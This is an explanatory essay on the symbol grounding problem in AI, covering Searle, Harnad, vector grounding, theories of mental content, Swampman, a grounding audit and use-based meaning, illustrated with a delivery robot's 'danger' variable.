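# Grounded and ungrounded representation in AI: whether meaning can be built into basic units, and what that would do for safety

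## What it would mean for a unit inside a machine to have meaning

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind, grounding is whatever connects a representation to the thing it is about. People take this connection for granted in their own thoughts. A thought about Paris is about Paris without anyone having to interpret it. Programmers and researchers attach human words to the internal states of computers, but philosophers have argued for decades over whether those states mean anything independently of the people who interpret them. The question now has practical importance because some designers propose to build AI systems from basic units with fixed meanings of their own, hoping that such systems will be easier to understand and control.

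Suppose a program that steers a delivery robot has a variable named "danger". When the camera software detects something large approaching fast, the variable changes from 0 to 1 and the robot stops. The name doesn't make the variable about danger, because the programmer could rename it "x17" and the robot would stop in all the same places. Its meaning might instead come from its link to the camera, its effect on the wheels, or the programmer's purpose in adding it. These can give it different meanings. The programmer may have intended it to represent danger, but it responds to large, fast-moving shapes whether or not they are harmful, so it may be about those shapes, if it is about anything.

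### Vehicles, contents and labels

A representation is an internal state that a system uses to stand for something. Its vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, here a memory cell that holds a 0 or a 1. Its content is what it represents, such as danger or fast-moving shapes. Its label is the word someone has attached to the unit, which may not match the content. Even the scientists who use the word "representation" most disagree about it. In a 2026 symposium on The Brains Blog, Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa defended "neuronal representation" against the charge that the concept is defective, and treated its ambiguity as a sign that the science is still in progress.

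A primitive is a unit that a system does not build out of other units. This definition describes the system's architecture and leaves open where the unit's content comes from. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call a representation basic when its content does not derive from other states that already have content. Their example is the edge detectors in the primary visual cortex. Shape detectors at later stages of visual processing are not basic, because part of their content derives from the edge detectors. A programmer can make "danger" a primitive with one line of code, but that line does not make its content basic in this sense.

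Intrinsic content is content that a unit has whether or not any outside observer interprets it. Derived content is content that a unit has only because people interpret it that way, as ink on a page does. Intrinsic content can depend on the outside world, since, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, a state could owe its meaning to its relations with things outside the system. It also doesn't imply a mind. In a 2026 post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they stress that a system can have states with content without understanding language or being conscious. They draw the boundary a little differently from other writers, counting the sentences people utter as intrinsically meaningful, unlike words that ants happen to trace in the sand. This difference hardly matters for a variable in a program, whose status is in doubt either way.

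### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) makes the best-known argument that computer programs have only derived content. Searle, a philosopher, used the example of a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer no, though this isn't stated in the story, and Schank's program could give answers of the same kind. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the stories. Searle tested this claim by imagining himself doing the program's job by hand.

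In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing. He follows English rules for matching characters across the batches by their shapes and for choosing which characters to pass back out. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he passes out answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, though he still understands none of the Chinese. A computer that runs the same rules has nothing the man lacks, so it does not understand the story either. In Searle's terms, it has syntax, which is rules for handling symbols, but no semantics, because the symbols mean something only to the people who write the program and read its output.

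Searle had already heard the main replies, including the systems reply from some researchers at Berkeley. They argued that the man, the rulebook and the scratch paper form a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside the man, but he still understands no Chinese. This persuades only someone who already accepts that a person must understand whatever any part of the person understands, which a defender of the systems reply will not accept.

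The reply from Yale bears more directly on the delivery robot. In this reply, the computer is connected to a television camera and motors, so its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that symbol manipulation is not enough by itself, and he denies that adding a camera and motors helps. Even if some of the characters that reach the room come from a camera, the man inside still has only characters. But the thought experiment may be testing for consciousness as well as content. Thirty years later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts, Searle stated the conclusion in terms of both consciousness and intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way a mental state is directed at something. A symbol fed by the camera might be about approaching trucks even though nothing in the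 robot is aware of a truck, and the man's failure to understand the characters does not rule that out.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Harnad (1990) turned Searle's example into a question about symbols. He defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens, either primitive or built from primitives, together with explicit rules that operate only on the tokens' shapes. The whole system must also be open to a systematic interpretation, so that people can read its strings as describing objects and states of affairs. Harnad asked how that interpretation could belong to the system itself rather than being "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads.

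Harnad's example is a learner who has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. In the easier version, the learner already speaks another language. Looking up a word leads only to other unknown words, so the search never reaches what anything means. Cryptologists manage something similar with dead languages, but they draw on a first language, knowledge of the world, word-frequency statistics, and good guesses about what an ancient people would have written about. In the harder version, the learner has no first language, and Harnad thinks the task is impossible. He adds in a footnote that the entire body of Chinese literature would be no more use than the dictionary. A language model that learns only from text is close to this second learner's position.

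Harnad proposed tying the elementary symbols not to other symbols but to learned detectors that pick out horses or stripes from sensory input. "Zebra" can then be defined as "horse" plus "stripes", and someone who has seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could recognise one at first sight. In *Vector Grounding*, a 2023 post on the blog Skywritings, Harnad estimated that about 1,000 words need to be grounded directly. Once a learner can recognise and handle the things those words name, definitions alone can supply the rest of the dictionary. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build meaning into basic units, since a small set of well-grounded primitives would be enough to ground everything else. However, all of the difficulty then lies in grounding the primitives, because definitions cannot do it.

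### From symbols to vectors

Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate discrete symbols, but the language models behind today's chatbots work differently. A model first splits its text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, or vector, that can be pictured as a point in a space with very many dimensions. Each layer of the network in turn transforms these vectors, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens. Researchers call the intermediate values activations. At the end, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context. As a result, words that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that are close together.

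The individual numbers in such a vector do not usually correspond to anything a person could name, so researchers look for directions instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which Park, Choe and Veitch formalize in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, high-level concepts correspond to directions in the model's representation space. If *h* is the vector of activations at some layer and *w* is a vector of length one along the supposed "danger" direction, the inner product *w · h* measures how strongly the concept is present. Replacing *h* with *h + αw*, with *α* positive, ought to make the model behave as though there were more danger. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) reports that simple linear classifiers, called probes, can recover features such as the sentiment of a text or the state of a game from a network's activations, and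 that researchers have steered language models along such directions.

The nearest thing in a language model to the robot's "danger" variable is probably a direction rather than a reserved slot in memory, which makes the vehicle hard to identify. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied function vectors, compact representations that drive a model's performance on a task it has picked up from its prompt. They extracted these vectors from prompts in different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found that even vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost nothing in common. Another set of vectors in the same models, which they call concept vectors, varied less across formats. Someone who finds a direction and names it "danger" may therefore have found one vehicle among several, and perhaps not the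 one that drives behaviour. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues on more general grounds against expecting a single kind of vehicle, or a single format, in a neural network.

Vectors have one advantage over the older symbols. The robot's programmer could have used "lunch" just as well as "danger", whereas the position of a model's vector for "danger" depends on how people use the word. But the model learns that use from patterns in text, which is only more words. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate Harnad's problem with arithmetic in place of rules about shapes. They ask how vectors that a network manipulates only by their numerical values could refer to things in the world, when they visibly relate only to other vectors. Harnad doubts that vectors have even this advantage, and in the Skywritings post he treats them as symbols like any others, which might as well be strings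 of 0s and 1s. Adding images may not solve the problem. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports a 2024 argument of Harnad's that a model trained on images as well as text has exchanged its Chinese-Chinese dictionary for a Chinese-image dictionary, in which the images too are only statistics. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models can still refer to the world, and others disagree. The answer depends on what determines a representation's content.

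### Five senses of grounding

People who call a system "grounded" often mean quite different things by it. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five.

| Sense | What the representation connects to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing in the world that it is about | The word "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory and motor representations in the same system | "Football" and the sight of a pitch, the sound of a ball, the movement of kicking |
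| Relational | Other words or concepts | "Bachelor" and "unmarried male" |
| Communicative | What a partner in conversation means by the same word | Asking someone to rephrase an ambiguous remark |
| Epistemic | Entries in a store of facts | MYCIN, an early medical program, searching its rules on blood infections for a diagnosis |

The delivery robot could have everything in the last four rows. Its "danger" variable might be linked to stored camera images and to a definition such as "likely to cause injury". It might also check with its operator what counts as dangerous and consult a database of hazards. Someone could still ask what any of this is about. The database entries, the operator's words and the robot's record of those words can give meaning to something else only if they already have meaning themselves. A stored image of a truck may be tied to the world because it resembles a truck,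 but that tie comes from the resemblance rather than from the link between the variable and the image.

Coelho Mollo and Millière allow one exception. The meaning of a logical word like "and" may consist entirely in the inferences it licenses, so it needs only relations to other words. A word like "danger" needs more, because many networks of concepts are internally coherent, and something outside the network has to determine which of them fits the actual world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only grounding in the referential sense leads from symbols to the world instead of to more symbols.

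This looks like a rejection of Harnad, whose remedy was sensorimotor. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he still describes ChatGPT as lacking direct sensorimotor grounding. But the disagreement is narrower than the vocabulary suggests. Harnad's test is whether a system can recognise and manipulate apples rather than pictures of them, and the Skywritings post agrees outright that the problem concerns the referents of words. They still disagree about whether a system without senses and a body can reach those referents. Cojocariu, who regards the vector grounding problem as unsolved, also accepts in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026) that the referential sense is the relevant one.

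### Behaviour, legibility and control

An engineer who wants a robot to avoid hitting people may not need its symbols to be grounded. According to Harnad, grounding is strictly a problem for those who model minds, and if ungrounded symbols deliver all the performance an engineer wants, there is no reason to insist on intrinsic meaning. But Harnad also suspected that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. Harnad's example was a program that describes a scene sensibly for some time, then shows that it does not "know" that a telephone stays put when someone hangs up and leaves the room. Its programmers miss the gap because they read their own meanings into its symbols. Harnad suggested that computers should perhaps be trained in Chinese code to keep their programmers from over-interpreting them.

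Grounding could affect safety through behaviour, legibility and controllability. A robot whose "danger" unit refers to danger might act differently from one whose unit has only borrowed meaning, especially in situations its designers never foresaw. Legibility is how well people can tell from internal states what a system represents, and grounding might not improve it at all. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of language models are partly or wholly "alien", tracking features that help with prediction or reward but match no human concept. A well-grounded unit could then still be badly labelled. Controllability is how reliably people can change what a system does in the way they intend. An operator who turns up "danger" wants more caution around real hazards, and getting it may depend on whether the unit refers to hazards or merely to whatever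 accompanied them in training.

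## Tests for whether content belongs to the system itself

A "danger" unit may refer to hazards or only to things that tend to accompany them, depending on what gives a state its content. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of content that don't require an interpreter. Most begin with causes, since a truck causes changes in a robot whether or not anyone is watching.

### Why content needs the possibility of error

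The simplest causal theory holds that a state represents whatever causes it. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, objected that this would make mistakes impossible, a difficulty he called the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the objection with a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. Paper caused the person's "cat" state, so the simple theory implies that the state represents "cat or crumpled paper" and that the person made no mistake. Anything else mistaken for a cat would be added to the content in the same way.

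A "cat" state is about cats in particular only if some uses of it could count as wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this by contrasting smoke, which means fire only if there really is a fire, with thoughts, since someone can think there is a fire when there is none. An operator who complains of a false alarm treats the delivery robot's "danger" unit like a thought, because the complaint assumes the unit was wrong to go to 1 when there was no danger. If the unit's content were whatever sets it off, a plastic bag that stopped the robot would be part of what "danger" meant, and there would be no fault to repair.

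A theory also has to exclude causes that don't involve mistakes. A question about Fido can make someone think of dogs even though they haven't mistaken the question for a dog. When someone sees a dog, the pattern on their retina also causes the thought, but the thought is about the dog.

### Informational theories

Fred Dretske based his theory of representation on a relation he called indication. A state *R* indicates a condition *C* if, given suitable background conditions, P(*C* | *R*) = 1. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, but would not if squirrels rang them too. A state can't indicate *C* when *C* is absent, so to allow for error Dretske added that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It acquires this function when evolution or learning recruits it to guide movement because it indicates *C*. A heart that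 has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood, and similarly a state can misrepresent by failing to indicate what it has the function of indicating.

Dretske found a hard case in certain ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them point towards magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen that kills them. If the internal magnets have the function of indicating low oxygen, they seem to have misrepresented where it is. But their function may only be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still did correctly. Evolution favoured magnets that did both, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

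Dretske then proposed that a creature represents the distant condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearby signals could be the content instead. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, so the list is fixed after all. The proposal would also deny content to innate senses, and Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement.

Fodor tried to exclude the wrong causes without mentioning functions. *meaning and mental representation 24* (2007), a blog post, explains his idea, asymmetric dependence, with an example in which mice and shrews both set off a person's "mouse" state. Shrews set it off only because they look like mice, so if mice didn't set it off, shrews wouldn't either. But if shrews didn't set it off, mice still would. The state is therefore about mice, and a shrew that sets it off has caused an error.

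The frog is a harder case. It shoots out its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing, which in a pond is usually a fly but could be a pellet. The signal in its brain might mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". Flies set off the signal only because they are small, dark and moving, so Fodor's test favours the third meaning, and on that reading a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. If all the small, dark, moving things around the frog were flies, a signal that indicated one would also indicate the other, so Dretske's theory would give no single answer. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a critique of both philosophers, also objects that Fodor's account is circular, because it describes error as the misapplication of a symbol, and the idea of applying a symbol depends on the concepts the account is supposed to explain.

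### Teleological theories

Teleological theories, or teleosemantics, hold that a state's content depends on the function for which natural selection or learning preserved it. Ruth Millikan treats every representation as a message from a part that produces it to a part that uses it. The frog's visual system produces the signal, and the mechanism that launches the tongue uses it. On her account, the signal's content is what had to be true for this mechanism to do its work on the past occasions that explain why frogs still have it. The mechanism fed frogs, which it could do only when there was food in front of them, so the signal means "frog food here". A frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore wrong.

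Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual system responds to. It can't detect nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for responding to that. On Neander's theory, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there, so responding to the pellet is not an error. A brain-damaged frog that lunges at an experimenter's hand would still be making one. Neander answers the problem raised by the bacteria by arguing that a visual system responds to light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round, so its states represent the objects.

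Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu illustrates the difference. These imaginary animals are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them respond to red. They enjoy the sight and climb a hill each morning to see it, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in a kimu means that the place is free of snorf, even though a kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence. On Neander's theory, the state means "red".

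Both theories could apply to a robot that had learned when to stop instead of following a programmer's rule. Suppose training rewarded the robot for avoiding collisions, and it learned to stop for large, fast-moving shapes. By Millikan's reasoning, its "danger" unit means that a collision is near, so the unit is wrong when a large shadow makes the robot stop. By Neander's reasoning, the unit means a large, fast-moving shape. Neander's reading better predicts what the robot will do next, though Millikan's is closer to what the trainers wanted.

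Nicholas Shea sets three conditions for a system to count as representational. It must produce some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and circumstances. That outcome must have been stabilised by selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival. And the system must produce it through internal parts that correlate with features of the environment or mirror their structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the robustness condition, while one that also responds to light just meets it. Shea accepts a designer's purpose in place of a history of selection, which matters for engineered systems.

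None of these theories has won general agreement. In a comment under *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Frances Egan wrote that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as fine-grained as people ordinarily assume. Some defenders reply that a frog's signal has no precise content and doesn't need one. That may be right for frogs, but a robot may reach a street its designers never tested, where the candidate contents of its signal apply to different things for the first time.

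### Swampman and the role of history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined an exact physical double of himself that forms by chance when particles collide. The double, Swampman, talks and acts just as Davidson would have, and his friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors, has learned nothing, and nobody designed him. If functions come from history, nothing in his head has a function, so on the standard teleological theories he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions.

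Many people find this absurd. Millikan and Neander answer that the intuition is mistaken, much as someone in 1700 could have wrongly supposed that there might be water that wasn't H₂O. David Papineau answers that the theory concerns what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Bence Nanay drops the appeal to history and defines a trait's function by what would contribute to the organism's fitness. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, proposes a compromise in which Swampman's states come to have content, provided they persist for a suitable causal reason.

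When an engineer copies a network from one robot to another, the copying connects the second network to the training that shaped the first. Davidson's Swampman has no such connection to Davidson, whom he resembles only by coincidence. A closer counterpart to Swampman would be a network whose parameters matched, by luck, those that training would have produced. It would behave just like the trained network, but on a strictly historical theory its states would have no content.

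In *Meaning & Agency*, Abram Demski (2023) adopts a teleosemantic theory of reference as part of an effort to clarify concepts used in AI alignment. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* gives his central idea, that the meaning of something is what it has been optimized to reflect. A map is about a city, rather than the reverse, because the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the city. In the case of a language model, evolution optimized people, people optimized gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in training), and gradient descent optimized the model, but Demski sees no need to require that the chain start with evolution.

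Lies look like a counterexample, because someone who falsely says that the sun is green today has not chosen those words to fit the facts. Demski replies that the words get their meaning from a larger process, the community's effort to keep language meaningful, which includes norms against lying and misusing words.

Demski responds to the Swampman case by distinguishing two kinds of optimisation. A thing is historically optimised if some optimising process produced it. It is structurally optimised if the hypothesis that it serves a purpose predicts its features well, whatever its origin. Swampman's thoughts pass the structural test, but so does a cloud of gas whose atoms happen to spell "1+1=2" for an instant. Demski regards the choice between the two as open. The structural test would suit an inspector who has a network but no record of its training. However, James Diacoumis, whose comment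 prompted the post, objected that treating thoughts as if something had optimised them is no longer teleosemantics. The structural test also depends on which description an observer finds predictive, so it comes close to making content depend on an interpreter again.

Another comment on the post distinguishes intrinsic content from original content, which does not come from any other content. The literature often confuses the two. A state that an engineer designed might lack original content, because its function comes from the engineer's intentions, but still have intrinsic content once the system is running.

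### Whether meaning requires consciousness

Some critics think causes and history can never be enough to give a system meaning, because meaning has to be meaning for someone. Masi (2026), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, argues that intrinsically grounded meaning plausibly requires phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience, such as the pain of a toothache. Masi accepts that a body, images and human feedback may improve how a system functions, but argues that they still would not explain why its symbols should mean anything to it. One of Masi's examples is a drawing that people see sometimes as a vase and sometimes as two faces. The ink stays the same, so the meaning must come from the viewer's mind.

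The drawing shows that ink has only derived content, but that is already part of every theory described so far. It doesn't show that the viewer's brain states get their content from being conscious.

Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness*, take the opposite side. They distinguish structural meaning, the web of relations that links concepts with contexts and possible actions, from conscious access to it. They argue that meaning can extend beyond anyone's experience of it, because once Évariste Galois and others had introduced the mathematical notion of a group, groups had properties that nobody had yet thought about. The paper concludes that language models understand without being conscious. Its authors agree with Searle that the Chinese Room doesn't understand, but they attribute this to its primitive rulebook, which contains no model of the structure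 of meaning.

This reply is better at separating understanding from consciousness than at establishing reference, because relations among concepts do not by themselves connect a word like "truck" to the world. But Masi's requirement is of little use as a test, since Masi also holds that outside observation cannot fully capture consciousness.

### The audit of Quigley and Maynard

In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is grounded with an audit of how far it meets several separate requirements on a given kind of task. They stay neutral on what meaning is.

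The audit divides the route from word to meaning into three mappings. An encoder Φ turns a symbol *σ* into an internal state. A second mapping, Γ, turns internal states into concepts such as objects and spatial relations. An alignment *A* takes concepts to meanings, which for a robot might be actual objects in a room. The system therefore gives the symbol the meaning *A*(Γ(Φ(*σ*))). The audit measures the distance *d* between this and the intended meaning *I*(*σ*).

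Their example is a robot that hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl". Before testing it, the evaluator specifies the context (this kitchen, speaker and lighting), the type of meaning (here, reference to things in the world), the disturbances the robot should tolerate, and the population of kitchens in which to judge it. The other types of meaning are inference and social norms, and a system can do well on one type and badly on another.

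| Requirement | What it demands | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Weak authenticity | The mappings run inside the system | Nobody translates the command for the robot |
| Strong authenticity | The system also acquired them by learning or evolution | The robot learned what "red" and "mug" pick out through training relevant to kitchen work |
| Preservation | Single words keep their intended meanings, within a tolerance | "Red" doesn't drift towards orange |
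| Correlational faithfulness | Whole expressions match their intended meanings, within a tolerance | The robot settles on the mug that the speaker meant |
| Etiological faithfulness | The match comes from a mechanism that the system acquired because it brought success | A learned mechanism for spatial relations helps the robot find the right mug |
| Robustness | Small disturbances change the meaning only slightly | A typing error or dimmer light doesn't send the robot to a different object |
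| Compositionality | The meaning of the whole follows from the parts, including in new combinations | The robot copes with "the red mug behind the bowl" in an unfamiliar kitchen |

For preservation and correlational faithfulness, the evaluator checks that *d*(*A*(Γ(Φ(*σ*))), *I*(*σ*)) stays below a chosen tolerance, for single words in one case and for whole expressions in the other. Etiological faithfulness needs an intervention as well as a history. If *M* is the mechanism, its average causal effect is

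E[P(success | *M* switched on) − P(success | *M* switched off)],

and this must exceed a stated threshold. For robustness, the evaluator plots how far the meaning moves as disturbances grow and looks for a gentle curve instead of a sudden jump. Compositionality has two measures. One is the distance between the meaning the system gives a phrase and the meaning that results from combining its parts. The other is the share of new combinations that the system gets right, within a tolerance.

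Quigley and Maynard first apply the audit to model-theoretic semantics, the formal method in which a logician assigns each word to something in a mathematical structure. If the logician assigns "cat" to an element *c*, preservation and correlational faithfulness are perfect because the assignment defines the right answer, and composition is exact. But authenticity is only weak, and etiological faithfulness fails because the assignment wasn't learned through success at any task. Robustness is also poor, since changing one letter turns "cat" into "car". The method also doesn't tie *c* to actual cats.

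Language models do better on these tests for linguistic tasks than for tasks in the world. They acquire their mappings in training, so they have strong authenticity for linguistic tasks. They match human judgements of similarity fairly well on familiar text and usually tolerate small changes in wording, though adversarial prompts can shift their meanings drastically. They compose meanings adequately, but less reliably in unfamiliar constructions. They can meet the etiological requirement for language if some internal mechanism has the necessary causal effect. For tasks in the world, a model trained only on text has only weak authenticity and no history of success. Quigley and Maynard call such a system "fluent empty". Adding images helps with correlational faithfulness but doesn't guarantee etiological faithfulness.

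Quigley and Maynard predict that human language meets every requirement, with strong authenticity. People correct children who call a cat a dog, and they usually repair misunderstandings as they talk. Words such as "justice" and "quark" are grounded mainly in inference and social norms, since no one can point to their referents. Quigley and Maynard present no measurements for human language, which is also the benchmark against which they compare machines.

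The etiological requirement is the hardest to check. An evaluator needs the training history and must find and disable the relevant mechanism among perhaps billions of parameters. Showing that the system acquired the mechanism because it helped may require further training runs for comparison. Quigley and Maynard expect many evaluations to establish only correlational faithfulness.

Even a complete audit would not settle what the frog's signal means. Without the signal, the frog would starve whether the signal meant "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". The evaluator determines which reading counts as faithful by choosing the intended meaning. The audit also tests only the combined mapping from internal states to meanings, so two systems that divide up their concepts differently can get identical results. A good result is therefore limited evidence about any single labelled unit.

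### Four systems compared

The tests distinguish between a thermostat, the robot's hand-labelled "danger" variable, a text-trained model and a robot that learned by acting. The ratings below concern reference to the world, and those for the learning robot apply only if its training went well.

| System | Authenticity | Etiological faithfulness | Robustness | Compositionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
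| Thermostat | Weak | No | Good, except near the switching point | Nothing to combine |
| Hand-labelled "danger" variable | Weak | No | Depends on the programmer's rule | Only as far as the programmer wrote rules for it |
| Text-trained model | Weak for the world, strong for language | For language only | Good for small changes in wording | Workable but uneven |
| Robot that learned by acting | Strong | Yes, if disabling what it learned makes it fail | Good for ordinary changes in light and angle | Uncertain |

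A thermostat's metal strip bends as the room warms. If someone holds a candle under it, the heating stays off even in a cold house. The strip is then wrong about the room but right about the air beside it, which is the same problem the bacteria raised. The thermostat's designer gave it a function, but it responds to only one kind of input, so it fails Shea's robustness condition for the same reason as the plant that responds only to temperature.

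Disabling the hand-labelled variable would cause collisions, so it has a causal effect. It still fails the etiological requirement, because the robot did not acquire it by avoiding collisions. Where such a variable gives the right answers, Quigley and Maynard would call the system a "cargo cult", because the designer supplied the variable's meaning. Taddeo and Floridi similarly forbid designers to supply a system's meanings. Shea accepts a designer's purpose, so under his more lenient theory the variable could have content if the robot stops reliably in varied conditions.

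The text-trained model can do more with the word "danger" than either of these devices. It can explain why wet floors are dangerous and apply the word to new cases. But it was trained to predict words, and under the audit, predicting words does not count as avoiding hazards, however well the model does it.

The robot that learned by acting has the best claim to content of its own, at least for things it can see or bump into. But what it learned could differ from what its label suggests. Engineers could test this by showing it a harmless balloon moving quickly past and a stationary hole in the pavement. If it stops for the balloon and drives into the hole, it has learned to recognise large, fast shapes, not danger. Quigley and Maynard call this an "authentic failure", in which the system has genuinely learned something, but the wrong thing.

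## Meaning from use, and how much language models get from it

Use-based theories of meaning hold that a unit gets its content from its relations to other units and its role in processing. A model that has learned only from text can explain why wet floors are dangerous, and on these theories that ability is most of what it takes to mean danger. These theories are the main rival to the idea that a unit could have a fixed meaning of its own, because they imply that a unit with no connections to others would have no role and so no meaning.

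The philosopher Ned Block has defended a version of the idea that meaning comes from use. In his version, called inferential-role semantics, a concept's content is its role in reasoning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, borrow Block's example of the equation *f = ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them. Most people can say very little about what forces ultimately are, but their thoughts about the equation are still meaningful.

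### The case for meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill were answering a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. In it, an intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns from statistical patterns to imitate the islanders' messages. The octopus has never seen anything on land, so its skill with the word "coconut" would not help it pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean.

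Piantadosi and Hill object that this takes for granted that reference determines meaning. People understand "justice", which has no referent that anyone can find, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't have one. People once used "morning star" and "evening star" without knowing that both refer to the same planet. Even "postage stamp" is less tied to its referents than it seems. A country could issue glass stamps, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the term has considered all these cases. They know roughly that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

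Text could teach a model these roles because people's concepts shaped the text, much as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity shapes them. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a 1980 result that a one-dimensional record of a system's behaviour is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions. They think how much a given model has recovered is an empirical question, which can be settled only by examining its internal states, not its architecture or training data. A network that matched a trained one only by luck would therefore have the same meanings, which contradicts strictly historical theories.

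Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and not others. On this view, the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", much as people who had never heard of H₂O lacked part of the role of "water". This is a reasonable account of "justice", but it is less reassuring for the delivery robot. The robot's "danger" unit is about particular trucks and holes in the pavement, so its operators need the part that Piantadosi and Hill call optional.

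### Relabelling

The main objection to a purely relational theory is older than computers. Bertrand Russell held that people know only the structure of the external world, and the mathematician Max Newman replied that this would amount to knowing almost nothing. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, defined sameness of structure exactly. Take a set of objects *A* with a relation *R* and a set *B* with a relation *S*. They have the same structure if some one-to-one pairing *f* of their members satisfies

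*R*(*x*, *y*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)).

If *A* is a group of people and *R* is acquaintance, dots joined by lines can have the same structure without resembling the people.

One of Newman's footnotes describes four people in a ring. Suppose Ann knows Bob, Bob knows Cho, Cho knows Dee and Dee knows Ann, but Ann and Cho are strangers, as are Bob and Dee. A machine has four units, with links between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign each unit to a different person. If linked units must stand for acquainted people, unit 1 can still stand for any of the four, and unit 2 for either of that person's two acquaintances. Those two choices determine who units 3 and 4 stand for, so 4 × 2 = 8 assignments remain. The structure rules out 16 of the 24 assignments but doesn't determine who any unit stands for.

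The same holds for any structure. If *f* is an assignment that preserves the relations, and *π* is a rearrangement of the things in the world that also preserves them, then applying *f* and then *π* gives another assignment that fits equally well. Relations alone therefore fix content only up to a relabelling that preserves them.

One reply is that real structures are rarely so symmetric. Suppose the links also record how long the people have known each other, say one, two, three and four years around the ring. Only one of the 24 assignments now fits. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that the vectors in trained networks are asymmetric enough for this to work. One team matched a vision model's vectors to a language model's using only the similarities within each model, with no image-word pairs. For ten classes, they could check all of the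 roughly 3.6 million possible matchings, and they got up to 100% of the classes right. When they used a faster method to classify photographs into ten kinds, it was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Two other researchers found that matching becomes easier as the number of concepts grows, because each concept has its own pattern of similarities to the rest.

But this reply assumes that everyone already knows which relation in the world the links stand for. Newman pointed out that a purely structural theory can't assume that. Take an assignment that the figures ruled out, with unit 1 for Ann, 2 for Cho, 3 for Bob and 4 for Dee. Now define a new relation that holds between Ann and Cho to degree one, Cho and Bob to degree two, Bob and Dee to degree three, and Dee and Ann to degree four. The units fit this relation perfectly. The same trick works with four trucks. For any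 assignment *f*, the relation

*S* = {(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) : *R*(*x*, *y*)}

has exactly the right structure. To say that some relation or other among a group of things has a given structure is therefore to say only that there are enough things in the group. The success of blind matching doesn't answer this, because the researchers chose the relation on both sides, namely similarity between vectors.

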